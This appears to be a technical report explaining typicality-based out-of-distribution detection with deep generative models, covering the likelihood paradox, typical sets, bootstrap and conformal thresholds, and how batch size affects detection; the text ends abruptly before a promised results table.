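# Typicality tests for out-of-distribution detection with deep generative models

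## Why an unusually high likelihood can be a warning sign

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning system comes from a different distribution than the system's training data. It is needed because a classifier assigns one of its labels to every input. A network trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of object will also assign one of those ten labels to a house number or a chest X-ray, often with high confidence. A detector placed before the classifier can hold such inputs back or send them to a person. Its designers normally have many in-distribution examples and no OOD ones, since they cannot list in advance everything that might turn up.

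One approach needs only in-distribution examples. Engineers train a deep generative model, a neural network that represents the distribution of its training data, and score each new input x by its log-likelihood under that model, log p(x). A typicality test uses this score to flag an input, or a batch of inputs, whose log-likelihood is too far below or above the average for training data. The upper limit seems counterintuitive because it rejects inputs for fitting the model too well, and for decades the standard rule used only the lower limit.

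### Models with a computable likelihood

The test works with any generative model whose p(x) can be computed or closely approximated. Early experiments mostly used three families of models. An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, and log p(x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of those predictions. A normalizing flow, such as Glow, uses an invertible function to map x to a vector z with a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, and computes log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|. The last term corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes space around x. A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates data from hidden variables and typically yields only a lower bound on log p(x).

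Newer image models also provide likelihoods. Flow matching trains a continuous normalizing flow, which carries noise to data along a learned velocity field and allows an exact density. Diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into data step by step, have a deterministic variant with a computable likelihood. Generative adversarial networks are outside the scope of this report because they have no tractable likelihood.

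For continuous data, p(x) is a density, not a probability. The probability that a sample lands in a region is the integral of the density over that region, so a small enough region can have almost no probability even if its density is very high.

### The one-sided rule and its failure

Christopher Bishop proposed using a density model this way in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). He was concerned with networks that monitor oil flow in pipelines, which may produce unreliable outputs when their inputs differ from the training data. Operators therefore need a measure of how novel an input is. The resulting one-sided rule flags x when log p(x) falls below a threshold τ, which the user sets from in-distribution data. Kim and Yoon still start from this rule in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026).

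Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) recount in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that Bishop trained a model on four classes of data and detected inputs from a fifth by their low likelihood. They suspect that this success was either a coincidence or a product of the data's low dimension, since each input had just 16 features.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that the rule failed badly on images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of house numbers from Google Street View (a pairing written as CIFAR-10 → SVHN). They also trained it on FashionMNIST, greyscale pictures of clothing, and tested it on MNIST, handwritten digits. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by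 the number of pixel values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Its own training images | Its own test images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

The model assigns SVHN images of house numbers a higher log-likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, by just over one bit per dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is roughly 3,300 bits per image. Any likelihood threshold low enough to accept CIFAR-10 images will accept SVHN images more easily.

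Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. A few outlier images did not cause the gap, because the whole histogram of SVHN log-likelihoods sat to the right of the CIFAR-10 one. The gap persisted throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows made almost no difference. PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same effect, and so did Glow on other pairings, such as training on CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and testing on SVHN. But a Glow trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 images the higher likelihood, so flagging low-likelihood inputs works on that pairing, as Bishop would have expected.

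Constant images received the highest likelihoods of all, with one scoring 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model. Yet Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like SVHN's house numbers, despite their high likelihood, and that the FashionMNIST model has never generated the all-black image to which it assigns its highest likelihood.

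### Entropy and the typical set

The most probable outcome can be one that almost never occurs. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails. But only one sequence is all heads, while about 17 trillion have ten tails, so exactly ten tails comes up in about 13 percent of rounds and all heads in fewer than one round in 37,000. An observer who saw 100 heads in a row would be right to suspect a different coin, even though that sequence has the highest likelihood under this one.

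Information theory has a name for the outcomes that do occur. The entropy of a distribution p, written H, is the expected value of −log p(x) for inputs drawn from p. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The coin's entropy is 0.325 nats per toss. The (ε, N)-typical set consists of all sequences x₁, …, x_N whose average −log p lies within a small margin ε of the entropy:

H − ε ≤ (1/N) Σ −log p(xₙ) ≤ H + ε

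This form assumes that the N items are independent draws from the same distribution. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a sequence with exactly 10% tails has an average −log p equal to the entropy H. The all-heads sequence averages only 0.105 nats per toss, so it falls outside the typical set because its likelihood is too high.

The typical set matters because of the asymptotic equipartition property, which states that the average −log p of a sequence drawn from p converges to H as N grows. For N large enough, a random sequence therefore lies in the typical set with probability greater than 1 − ε. For the coin with ε = 0.1, about 87 percent of 100-toss sequences are typical (those with 6 to 14 tails). At 1,000 tosses, more than 99.99 percent are.

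The theorem describes sequences of draws, but it can also apply to a single image (N = 1) because an image has many dimensions. If the d coordinates of x are independent, log p(x) is a sum of d terms, and the single input behaves like a sequence of length d.

### The Gaussian shell

The cleanest case is the standard Gaussian in d dimensions, whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Taking the logarithm of its density gives

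−log p(x) = (d/2) log 2π + ½‖x‖²

where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the origin. Only the second term depends on x, and it is smallest at x = 0, so the origin is the densest point. To get the entropy, take the average. Each coordinate contributes its variance of 1 to ‖x‖², so ‖x‖² averages d, and

H = (d/2) log 2π + d/2

Subtracting one line from the other cancels the log 2π terms. What remains is |−log p(x) − H| = ½|d − ‖x‖²|, so a single point belongs to the typical set exactly when

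½|d − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε

Any point at distance √d from the origin satisfies this condition however small ε is, and a larger ε also admits points slightly nearer or farther. The typical set is therefore a shell of radius √d around the origin. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Nalisnick and colleagues derive a corresponding shell centered at μ with radius σ√d.

For a standard Gaussian with d = 100, the entropy is about 141.9 nats and the standard deviation of −log p(x) is √(d/2), or about 7.1 nats. At the origin, the densest point, −log p(x) is about 91.9 nats, which is 50 nats, or about seven standard deviations, below the entropy. If ε is two standard deviations, the typical set is a shell between distances of about 8.5 and 11.3 from the origin, and it contains about 95 percent of all draws. Morningstar and colleagues plotted 100,000 draws from this distribution. The draws cluster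 at a distance of around 10, and the origin is well separated from them in both distance and −log p(x).

The reason is volume, as with the coin. The density at the origin is e⁵⁰ times, or more than 10²¹ times, the density at a typical point. But the volume of a thin layer at distance r grows in proportion to r⁹⁹, so it is tiny near the origin. The density falls as e^(−r²/2), and the product of the two peaks at r = √99, just under 10. The chance that a draw lands within distance 1 of the origin is below one in 10⁷⁹.

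The gap grows with the dimension d. Measured in standard deviations, it is √(d/2), or about 2.8 for the 16 dimensions of Bishop's features and 39 for the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image. Bishop's data may not have been Gaussian, but these figures are consistent with the suspicion that the one-sided rule worked well enough because his features had few dimensions.

### From the Gaussian to image models

Nalisnick and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that image models behave in the same way, with SVHN and the blank images occupying high-density regions outside the typical set, and that the models never generate samples from those regions. Known mathematical results do not settle the conjecture. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) caution that the concentration results they know of cover only special classes of distribution, such as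 log-concave ones (a single-peaked family that includes the Gaussian), and that many practical distributions fall outside these classes.

There is nevertheless good evidence that generative models rarely sample from their densest regions, and some of it comes from newer models such as diffusion models. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that steers a diffusion model towards its densest regions. On CIFAR-10, they compared its images with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and none of the ordinary samples had a higher likelihood than the sampler's images. On larger images, the sampler produced cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring real photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and more blur raised it further. But researchers disagree about whether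 typicality fully explains the high scores of SVHN. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) attributes them to the simplicity of the images, while other researchers attribute them to errors in the model.

### Error rates and AUROC

Comparing detectors requires three measures. The false-alarm rate (type-I error) is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags. The detection rate, or power, is the share of OOD inputs that it correctly flags, and the share it misses is the type-II error. Both rates depend on the threshold, but the third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value well below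 0.5 means that the score tends to rank OOD inputs as less anomalous than in-distribution ones.

Some invented numbers show all three at work. Suppose a model has an entropy of 142 nats and meets nine inputs:

| Inputs | −log p(x) | Distance from 142 |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 131, 138, 142, 147, 153 | 11, 4, 0, 5, 11 |
| OOD | 95, 110, 128, 140 | 47, 32, 14, 2 |

A one-sided rule with a cutoff of −log p above 150 flags only the input at 153, which is in-distribution, so its false-alarm rate is one in five and its detection rate is zero. Pairing each of the four OOD inputs with each of the five in-distribution inputs gives 20 pairs, and the AUROC is the fraction in which the OOD input has the higher −log p. This happens in only 2 pairs (140 against 131 and 140 against 138), so the AUROC is 0.10.

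Scoring the same inputs by their distance from 142 and flagging any distance above 12 lowers the false-alarm rate to zero and raises the detection rate to three in four. The OOD input has the greater distance in 16 of the 20 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.80. The test misses the OOD input at 140 because its likelihood is ordinary.

### Testing on both sides

Real results are similar to the invented ones. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained flow-matching models and scored single images. The one-sided rule had an AUROC of 0.980 on SVHN → CIFAR-10 but 0.105 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, so the failure persisted despite eight years of improvement in generative models.

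Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would raise the first figure to 0.895 but lower the second to 0.020, and without OOD examples nobody can know which rule to use. A two-sided score, the distance of −log p(x) from its average on the training data, reached 0.790 on the first pairing and 0.954 on the second. This is slightly worse than flagging low likelihoods on the second pairing, but much better on the first, where that rule ranked inputs backwards.

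The pattern also appears without a neural network. When Wang and colleagues fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, the one-sided rule had an AUROC of 0.02 and the two-sided rule had an AUROC of 0.76.

One-sided rules are still useful when the direction is known. *FlowGuard* (2026) describes a detector for attackers who try to copy an energy network's intrusion-detection system by sending it synthetic queries. The detector flags only low likelihoods, but its designers first calibrated that direction on their own data and model, and they warn that others must do the same. The kind of data also matters, judging by the title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026).

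For images, and wherever we don't know whether out-of-distribution inputs will have higher or lower likelihoods, the typical set suggests a two-sided test. This test accepts inputs whose average −log p is close to the entropy H and flags those whose average is too high or too low. Deep generative models, unlike Gaussians, have no formula for H, so users must estimate it and then choose how large a difference to accept.

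## Running the test on a batch of inputs

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using a Test for Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes a test based on the typical set that needs only a trained model, its training data and some held-out data. It assesses whether a batch of M inputs x̃₁, …, x̃_M, taken together, came from the same distribution p* as the training data. Since p* cannot be evaluated, the test uses the model p in its place and checks whether the batch lies in the model's typical set.

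In the language of hypothesis testing, the null hypothesis is the default that stands unless the data contradict it:

H₀: the batch lies in the typical set of p.

H₁: the batch does not.

The test statistic is the distance between the batch's average −log p and an estimate Ĥ of the entropy:

T = | (1/M) Σ −log p(x̃ₘ) − Ĥ |

A large T is evidence against H₀, whether the batch is too unlikely or too likely. For M = 1, T is the typicality score of a single input.

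### The procedure

The first four steps take place before deployment:

1. Compute −log p(x) for all N training inputs. Their average is Ĥ.
2. Compute −log p(x) for every input in a held-out set that played no part in training, and store the values.
3. Draw M of the stored values at random, with replacement, and record how far their average lies from Ĥ. Repeat this K times.
4. Take the 0.99 quantile of the K distances as the threshold ε.

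The last step runs on each new batch:

5. Compute T and flag the batch as OOD if T is greater than ε.

Evaluating likelihoods takes nearly all the computing time. Step 5 requires M evaluations and one sum, while steps 3 and 4 only average stored numbers. The time per evaluation depends on the model. The flow-matching models of Bomatter and colleagues took about six minutes per 1,000 images on an L40S graphics processor. At that rate, evaluation takes about four and a half hours for their 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, half an hour for a held-out set of 5,000, and four seconds for a batch of ten.

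### A worked example

The 100-dimensional standard Gaussian shows the test at work without any estimation, because its entropy (141.9 nats) and the standard deviation of −log p for a single draw (7.07 nats) are already known. The average of M independent draws has a standard deviation of 7.07/√M. If that average is roughly normal, it stays within 2.58 standard deviations of the entropy 99 percent of the time, which gives these thresholds:

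| Batch size M | Standard deviation of the average | Threshold for 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.07 nats | 18.2 nats |
| 10 | 2.24 nats | 5.8 nats |
| 100 | 0.71 nats | 1.8 nats |

(The exact threshold for M = 1 is nearer 18.4, since the distribution is slightly skewed.)

Now take two batches of ten inputs, with these values of −log p:

- Batch A: 131, 149, 138, 144, 152, 136, 141, 147, 133, 140
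- Batch B: 128, 137, 131, 139, 126, 134, 130, 141, 133, 129

Batch A averages 141.1 nats, which is 0.8 from the entropy and well inside the threshold of 5.8, so it passes. Batch B averages 132.8 nats, which is 9.1 from the entropy, so the test flags it. A one-sided rule that rejects only low likelihoods would have passed Batch B, because its inputs have higher likelihoods than expected.

No input in batch B would fail the test on its own. The most extreme, at 126 nats, is 15.9 nats from the entropy, within the single-input threshold of 18.2. The evidence against the batch is that all ten values fall on the same side of the entropy. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1 could easily produce such a batch, since its draws average 132.4 nats.

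The example also shows why each batch size needs its own threshold. Batch B would pass if it were tested against the single-input threshold of 18.2. Applying the ten-input threshold of 5.8 to single inputs would wrongly flag about two in five in-distribution draws. A system that receives batches of varying size therefore needs a table of thresholds, which takes little computation to build from the stored values.

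These thresholds hold only if the inputs in a batch are independent. If a camera sends ten nearly identical frames, their average varies about as much as a single frame's value, so a threshold of 5.8 would again flag about two in five in-distribution batches. Resampling individual images from a held-out set does not reveal the problem, because the resampled batches contain unrelated images. For video, it is better to resample whole clips.

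*LACToS* (Hong, Kheirandish and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to find small anomalies inside an image, such as a tumour in a CT scan. It divides the image into superpixels (patches of adjacent pixels with similar colour) and treats the pixels of each patch as a batch. A 256 × 256 image yields about 2,600 patches of roughly 25 pixels. A diffusion model produces plausible reconstructions of the image, and the method compares each patch's average −log p with the entropy that the reconstructions imply. Independence is also the weak point here, because Hong and colleagues state that they assume the pixels within a patch are independent and identically distributed, which is rarely true of neighbouring pixels. The method still performed more robustly than earlier ones across their medical, facial and security images.

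### Estimating the entropy

For a neural network, Ĥ has to be estimated by averaging −log p. The average can be taken over many samples generated from the model, which follows the definition of entropy, or over the training data, as in step 1. The second method is called the resubstitution estimator.

The two agree only if the model is perfect. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) sets out the standard decomposition. For a large number of inputs from the true distribution p*,

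average of −log p = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when p equals p*. The resubstitution estimator thus approximates a cross-entropy, the quantity on the right, and not the entropy of the model. This is less of a defect than it sounds. New in-distribution batches are also draws from p*, so their averages settle around the same cross-entropy, apart from the effects of overfitting.

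Nalisnick and colleagues compared the two estimators using Glow. NotMNIST is a set of images of letters in many typefaces, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

| Pairing | M | Detection rate with training data | Detection rate with model samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST → NotMNIST | 10 | 69% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST → NotMNIST | 25 | 100% | 0% |
| ImageNet → SVHN | 2 | 78% | 29% |
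| ImageNet → SVHN | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 25 | 74% | 73% |

Samples did better in only one setting, FashionMNIST → MNIST at M = 2. The researchers attribute the poor results mostly to the samples' log-likelihoods being more spread out than those of real data, and ultimately to models that do not capture p* well enough. In their preliminary experiments, using samples hurt performance only slightly on MNIST but severely on ImageNet, which would fit that explanation, since ImageNet is much harder to model. The results in the table fit it less well, because the worst failure is on simple greyscale images of clothing and the gap on ImageNet nearly disappears in larger batches.

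A shifted centre would explain how detection can drop to zero while false alarms stay rare (they were 3 percent at M = 10 and 6 percent at M = 25). In the Gaussian example with M = 10, suppose that poor samples put Ĥ at 151.9 nats, ten too high. Held-out batches still average about 141.9 nats, so they lie about ten nats from Ĥ, and the 0.99 quantile of their distances rises to about 15.2. The test then accepts any average between 136.7 and 167.1 nats. In-distribution batches still pass, but the larger threshold weakens detection above the true entropy, so a batch averaging 160 nats also passes despite being 18 nats too high.

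Nalisnick and colleagues expected that better generative models would make it possible to average over model samples. Models have improved a great deal since, but the 2026 experiments with flow matching still average over real data. Some use validation data instead of training data. For example, *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026) does this when scoring single two-second segments of brain recordings.

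Using validation data instead of training data seems to make little difference. When Bomatter and colleagues switched from training to validation data, the AUROC for single images rose by 0.013 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN and fell by 0.001 on CIFAR-10 → CelebA. With a slow model, using validation data can cut the computation from four and a half hours to half an hour. A sample of 5,000 is more than enough to estimate the centre, since the sample average in the Gaussian example would have a standard error of only 0.1 nats.

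### Setting the threshold

The threshold has to allow for the ordinary variation between in-distribution batches. No formula gives that variation for a deep generative model, so step 3 simulates it with the bootstrap, a standard technique that draws new samples from an available sample as if it were the whole population.

The data for this must be held out because models fit their training examples too closely. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) measures this effect for individual examples with a memorization score, which is the log-likelihood of an example when it is in the training set minus its log-likelihood when it is left out. A positive score means training on the example made it more likely.

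The effect is also visible in the averages. Glow's gap between CIFAR-10 training and test images is 0.078 bits per dimension, or about 166 nats per image. This gap does not shrink as M grows, but the random variation of a batch average gets smaller. At a large enough M, a threshold taken from training batches would therefore flag nearly every new in-distribution batch.

Nalisnick and colleagues set α = 0.99. Here α is the confidence level, though statisticians usually use it for the false-alarm rate, so the intended false-alarm rate is 1 percent. In their preliminary runs, 0.99 gave slightly fewer false alarms than 0.95, with no notable difference in missed detections.

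They took their validation data from the test split of each data set. In each of ten runs, they used a new random split, with 5,000 images to set the threshold by bootstrap and another 5,000 for evaluation. Because both sets came from the same source, the validation images resembled the in-distribution images used for evaluation. That resemblance isn't guaranteed in deployment. If a hospital calibrates the test on last year's scans and then replaces its scanner, the old threshold may no longer give the intended false-alarm rate.

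Nalisnick and colleagues used K = 50 resamples and reported that larger values did not markedly change performance. But the 0.99 quantile of 50 distances is the largest of them or a value just below it. If the threshold is the largest of 50 independent distances, a new in-distribution batch will exceed it about 2 percent of the time on average, rather than the intended 1 percent. The rate also varies between sets of resamples, and will be above 5 percent for about one set in 13. In their main experiments, which estimated the entropy from training data, the false-alarm rates ranged from 0 to 5 percent.

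Davidson and MacKinnon (2001) point out in *Bootstrap Tests* that the outcome of any bootstrap test with finitely many resamples depends on the random numbers used to draw them. Using more resamples reduces this dependence and takes very little computation here, because once the held-out log-likelihoods are stored, 10,000 resamples require only 10,000 short averages.

More resamples cannot make up for a small held-out set, however. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give a stricter way to calibrate. Compute the statistic on n held-out cases, count how many are at least as extreme as the new one, and calculate

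p-value = (1 + count) / (n + 1)

Flagging a case when this value is at most 0.01 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1 percent if the held-out cases and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution. A 1 percent test needs at least 99 held-out cases. With n = 50, the smallest possible value is 1/51, or about 0.02, so the test could never flag anything.

To apply this to batches, a user can split the held-out set into non-overlapping batches. Five thousand images make 500 batches of ten, which is plenty, but only 50 batches of 100. The bootstrap is most useful with the larger batches, where it reuses images to simulate batches that the user cannot collect. Even the stricter guarantee holds only on average over the held-out sets that a user might have drawn. Bates and colleagues warn that someone with an unlucky set may see too many false alarms for as long as they use it.

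Nalisnick and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative to the bootstrap, a two-sample t-test comparing the average log-likelihoods of the batch and the training data, which needs no held-out set. They expected it to perform worse because it makes no allowance for small, harmless differences, but the results were close. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on NotMNIST at a batch size of M = 10, the t-test detected 67 percent of out-of-distribution batches with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, while the bootstrap detected 69 percent with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. Overfitting probably mattered little at such small batch sizes. Held-out data is more useful for large batches, where a constant gap in log-likelihood between training and new data would eventually dominate the test result.

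### What a verdict means

A rejection means that in-distribution batches rarely have an average this far from Ĥ. It does not mean that the batch has a 99 percent chance of being OOD. Suppose one batch in 1,000 is OOD and the test detects every OOD batch, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Among 1,000 batches, it will raise about 11 alarms, of which about ten will be false.

The test checks whether the batch as a whole looks like a sample from the model's distribution, so a rejection does not identify any particular input as strange. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a batch containing only the digit 1, tested against a model of all the MNIST digits. Every image belongs to the data set, but a large batch would still count as OOD because a fair sample would contain the other digits too. This alarm is useful for monitoring changes in incoming data, but it may be a nuisance to a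 user who wants to stop individual bad images.

A pass supports a much weaker conclusion than a failure does. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) shows that the statistic is a special case of maximum mean discrepancy, a general method for comparing two samples by the averages of chosen features. Here the only feature is log p(x), so the test cannot distinguish two distributions with the same average log p(x), even if they are otherwise very different. In the Gaussian example, the vector whose 100 coordinates all equal 1 has squared length 100, so its −log p is exactly the entropy. A batch made up of copies of this vector passes at every M, even though it is obviously not random noise.

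The test's null hypothesis is also the wrong one for some purposes. Under H₀, the batch is presumed typical, so the threshold limits how often the test wrongly flags typical batches but not how often it misses OOD ones. Nalisnick and colleagues remark that safety-critical applications should use the reverse null hypothesis, that the batch is not typical. The system would then accept a batch only on positive evidence that it is typical, and the threshold would limit how often it accepts OOD batches.

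They could not build such a test from their training data alone, because limiting wrong acceptances requires some knowledge of how OOD batches score, so they suggested using auxiliary data sets. Bomatter and colleagues meet the same obstacle with their own detector. They can control false alarms with held-out data, but controlling misses requires assumptions about how the OOD distribution relates to the training distribution. Auxiliary data can supply such assumptions for the kinds of OOD input they contain, but the limit may not hold for other kinds, which are often the ones designers most need to catch.

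The downstream classifier can still misclassify an input that the test correctly accepts as in-distribution. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) examined a hypothetical perfect detector, which rejects every OOD input and accepts every in-distribution one, with two classifier architectures and 27 OOD data sets. In most cases, more than 7 percent of the classifier's errors were on inputs the detector accepted.

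## Choosing the batch size

A larger batch makes the typicality test more sensitive, because averaging partly cancels random differences between inputs but does not reduce a shift that they all share. However, the user has to wait for more inputs, know that they belong together, and accept one result for the whole batch.

### How detection grows with M

Let σ be the standard deviation of −log p(x) among in-distribution inputs. As in the Gaussian example, the average over M independent inputs has a standard deviation of σ/√M. Suppose that OOD inputs have the same spread but a mean that is δσ higher or lower. The expected batch average then differs by δσ for every M, which is δ√M times the standard deviation of the batch average. *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026), which applies batch tests to a generative model in particle physics, likewise describes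 its test statistic as a signal plus noise that shrinks at the rate 1/√n.

With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and roughly normal averages, the test flags any batch whose average is more than 2.58σ/√M from the entropy. The detection rate is then about Φ(δ√M − 2.58), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For a shift of one standard deviation (δ = 1), this gives:

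| Batch size M | Threshold, in units of σ | Detection rate, all inputs OOD | Detection rate, one input in five OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.58 | 6% | – |
| 2 | 1.82 | 12% | – |
| 5 | 1.15 | 37% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 72% | 3% |
| 25 | 0.52 | 99% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.26 | over 99.9% | 28% |

The formula can also be solved for the batch size M. To detect 90 percent of OOD batches, M must be about (3.86/δ)², which is 4 for a shift δ of two standard deviations, 15 for one, 60 for a half and 240 for a quarter.

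Users seldom know δ because they do not know what the OOD inputs will be. But they can decide which shifts are too small to matter and keep M small enough that the test rarely flags them. For example, if ordinary wear on a camera lens moves the average by 0.05σ, the false-alarm rate rises from 1 percent to 2 percent at M = 100, 16 percent at M = 1,000, and 99 percent at M = 10,000.

### Mixed batches

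These detection rates assume that every input in the batch is OOD. If only five of 25 inputs are OOD, the average moves by 0.2σ instead of σ, and the detection rate falls from 99 to 6 percent, no better than testing a single OOD input alone. The required batch size grows with the inverse square of the OOD share, so returning to 99 percent would take a batch of 625 with 125 OOD inputs. If just one input in 25 is OOD, the detection rate is about 1 percent, the same as the false-alarm rate.

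Pooling can hide an input that would have failed by itself. Suppose one input in a batch of 25 lies ten standard deviations (10σ) from the entropy and the other 24 are ordinary. The outlier moves the batch average by 0.4σ, less than the threshold of 0.52σ, and the test flags only about 28 percent of such batches. The single-input test would flag the outlier almost every time.

Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on one-dimensional data in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*. Their ordinary data were about 2,000 points from an exponential distribution with mean 1, for which −log p(x) is x. In one experiment they added about five points near 9, a value that only one ordinary point in 8,000 exceeds. These raised the batch average by 0.02, slightly less than its standard deviation of 0.022. With the false alarm rate set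 at 5 percent, the typicality test flagged 16 percent of these batches. When the anomalies were about 90 points near 1.6, where ordinary data are plentiful, it flagged 3 percent, which is no better than chance. They add that anomalies can also cancel out if some have unusually high likelihoods and others unusually low ones.

Judging batches and judging single inputs are different tasks, which *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) calls group anomaly detection and point anomaly detection. Batches suit settings where OOD inputs arrive together, such as a hospital where a scanner fault affects every later scan. They work poorly for a public website that receives pictures from thousands of people, because an OOD picture will usually arrive among ordinary ones. The website's operators could first sort the pictures by account or device so that each batch has one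 source. The inputs must also be independent of one another.

Waiting for a full batch delays the alarm. A scanner that produces one image a minute needs 25 minutes to fill a batch of 25. If a fault begins partway through a batch, that batch will contain both normal and faulty images and may pass the test, so the alarm may not come until the end of the next batch. Testing the latest 25 images after each new one arrives shortens the delay, but it requires 25 times as many tests and creates more opportunities for false alarms.

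After an alarm, an operator still has to find out what went wrong. Ranking the inputs by typicality score will reveal an extreme one. If all of them have shifted slightly, as in batch B of the earlier example, the operator has to treat the whole batch as suspect.

### Results on image models

Nalisnick and colleagues ran the test in 2019 with six trained models, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. These are the shares of OOD batches that it flagged:

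| Model and training data | OOD data | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| | ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
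| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Detection was nearly perfect on nine of the twelve pairings with batches of ten images. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN, where the one-sided rule fails badly, the detection rate rose from 42 percent at M = 2 to 100 percent at M = 10. The normal approximation fits this increase well, since 42 percent for two images implies a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations, which should give more than 99 percent for ten.

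The assumption of a simple shift fits the VAE's results on MNIST less well. The detection rate barely changed between M = 10 and M = 25, although a simple shift would have raised it to nearly 100 percent. One possible reason is that a few images with extreme likelihoods make the average unstable.

The choice of model can matter more than the batch size. When models trained on FashionMNIST were tested on NotMNIST at M = 10, the detection rate was 100 percent with the VAE, 69 percent with Glow and 1 percent with PixelCNN. PixelCNN gives the letters of NotMNIST almost exactly the same spread of likelihoods as the clothing it was trained on, so a larger batch does not make them easier to detect. At M = 25, the test with PixelCNN flagged 5 percent of in-distribution batches and a smaller share of OOD batches. A Glow trained on CelebA gives CIFAR-10 images likelihoods that overlap with those of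 faces in much the same way.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the statistic separates in-distribution from OOD batches as M grows, unless the typical set of the OOD data lies inside the model's typical set. A model with higher entropy has a larger typical set, which is more likely to contain that of another distribution. In the power formula, the detection rate approaches 100 percent as M grows for any δ above zero, but at δ = 0 it never rises above the false-alarm rate.

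Detecting CIFAR-100 with a model trained on CIFAR-10 is close to that limit. CIFAR-100 is a similar set of small photographs with 100 classes, and the test flagged only about 20 percent of its batches even at M = 150. Under the normal approximation, this implies a shift of about 0.14 standard deviations, and a 90 percent detection rate would require batches of more than 700 images. The two datasets have separate classes, but both come from the same larger collection of web images, which would explain the similar likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues were not surprised by the result, but only because they mistakenly regard CIFAR-10 as a subset of CIFAR-100.

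### Other tests on the same batches

The 2019 experiments compared the typicality test with several alternatives. Four of them are general statistical tests:

- The t-test, the simpler alternative to the bootstrap, compares average log-likelihoods in one pass through the batch.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the whole distribution of log-likelihoods, by finding the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. It has to sort the batch, so its cost grows as M log M.
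- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many features at once through a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Here the kernel was based on the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the pixels. The cost grows as N × M × d for N training images with d dimensions, and the training images must be available when the test runs.
- Kernelized Stein discrepancy (KSD) checks the batch directly against the model, using the fact that certain combinations of a kernel and the gradient of log p(x) average zero for samples from p. It needs no training images at test time, but its cost grows as M² × d, and computing the model's gradients makes it the most expensive of the four.

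At M = 10, the models trained on FashionMNIST gave these detection rates:

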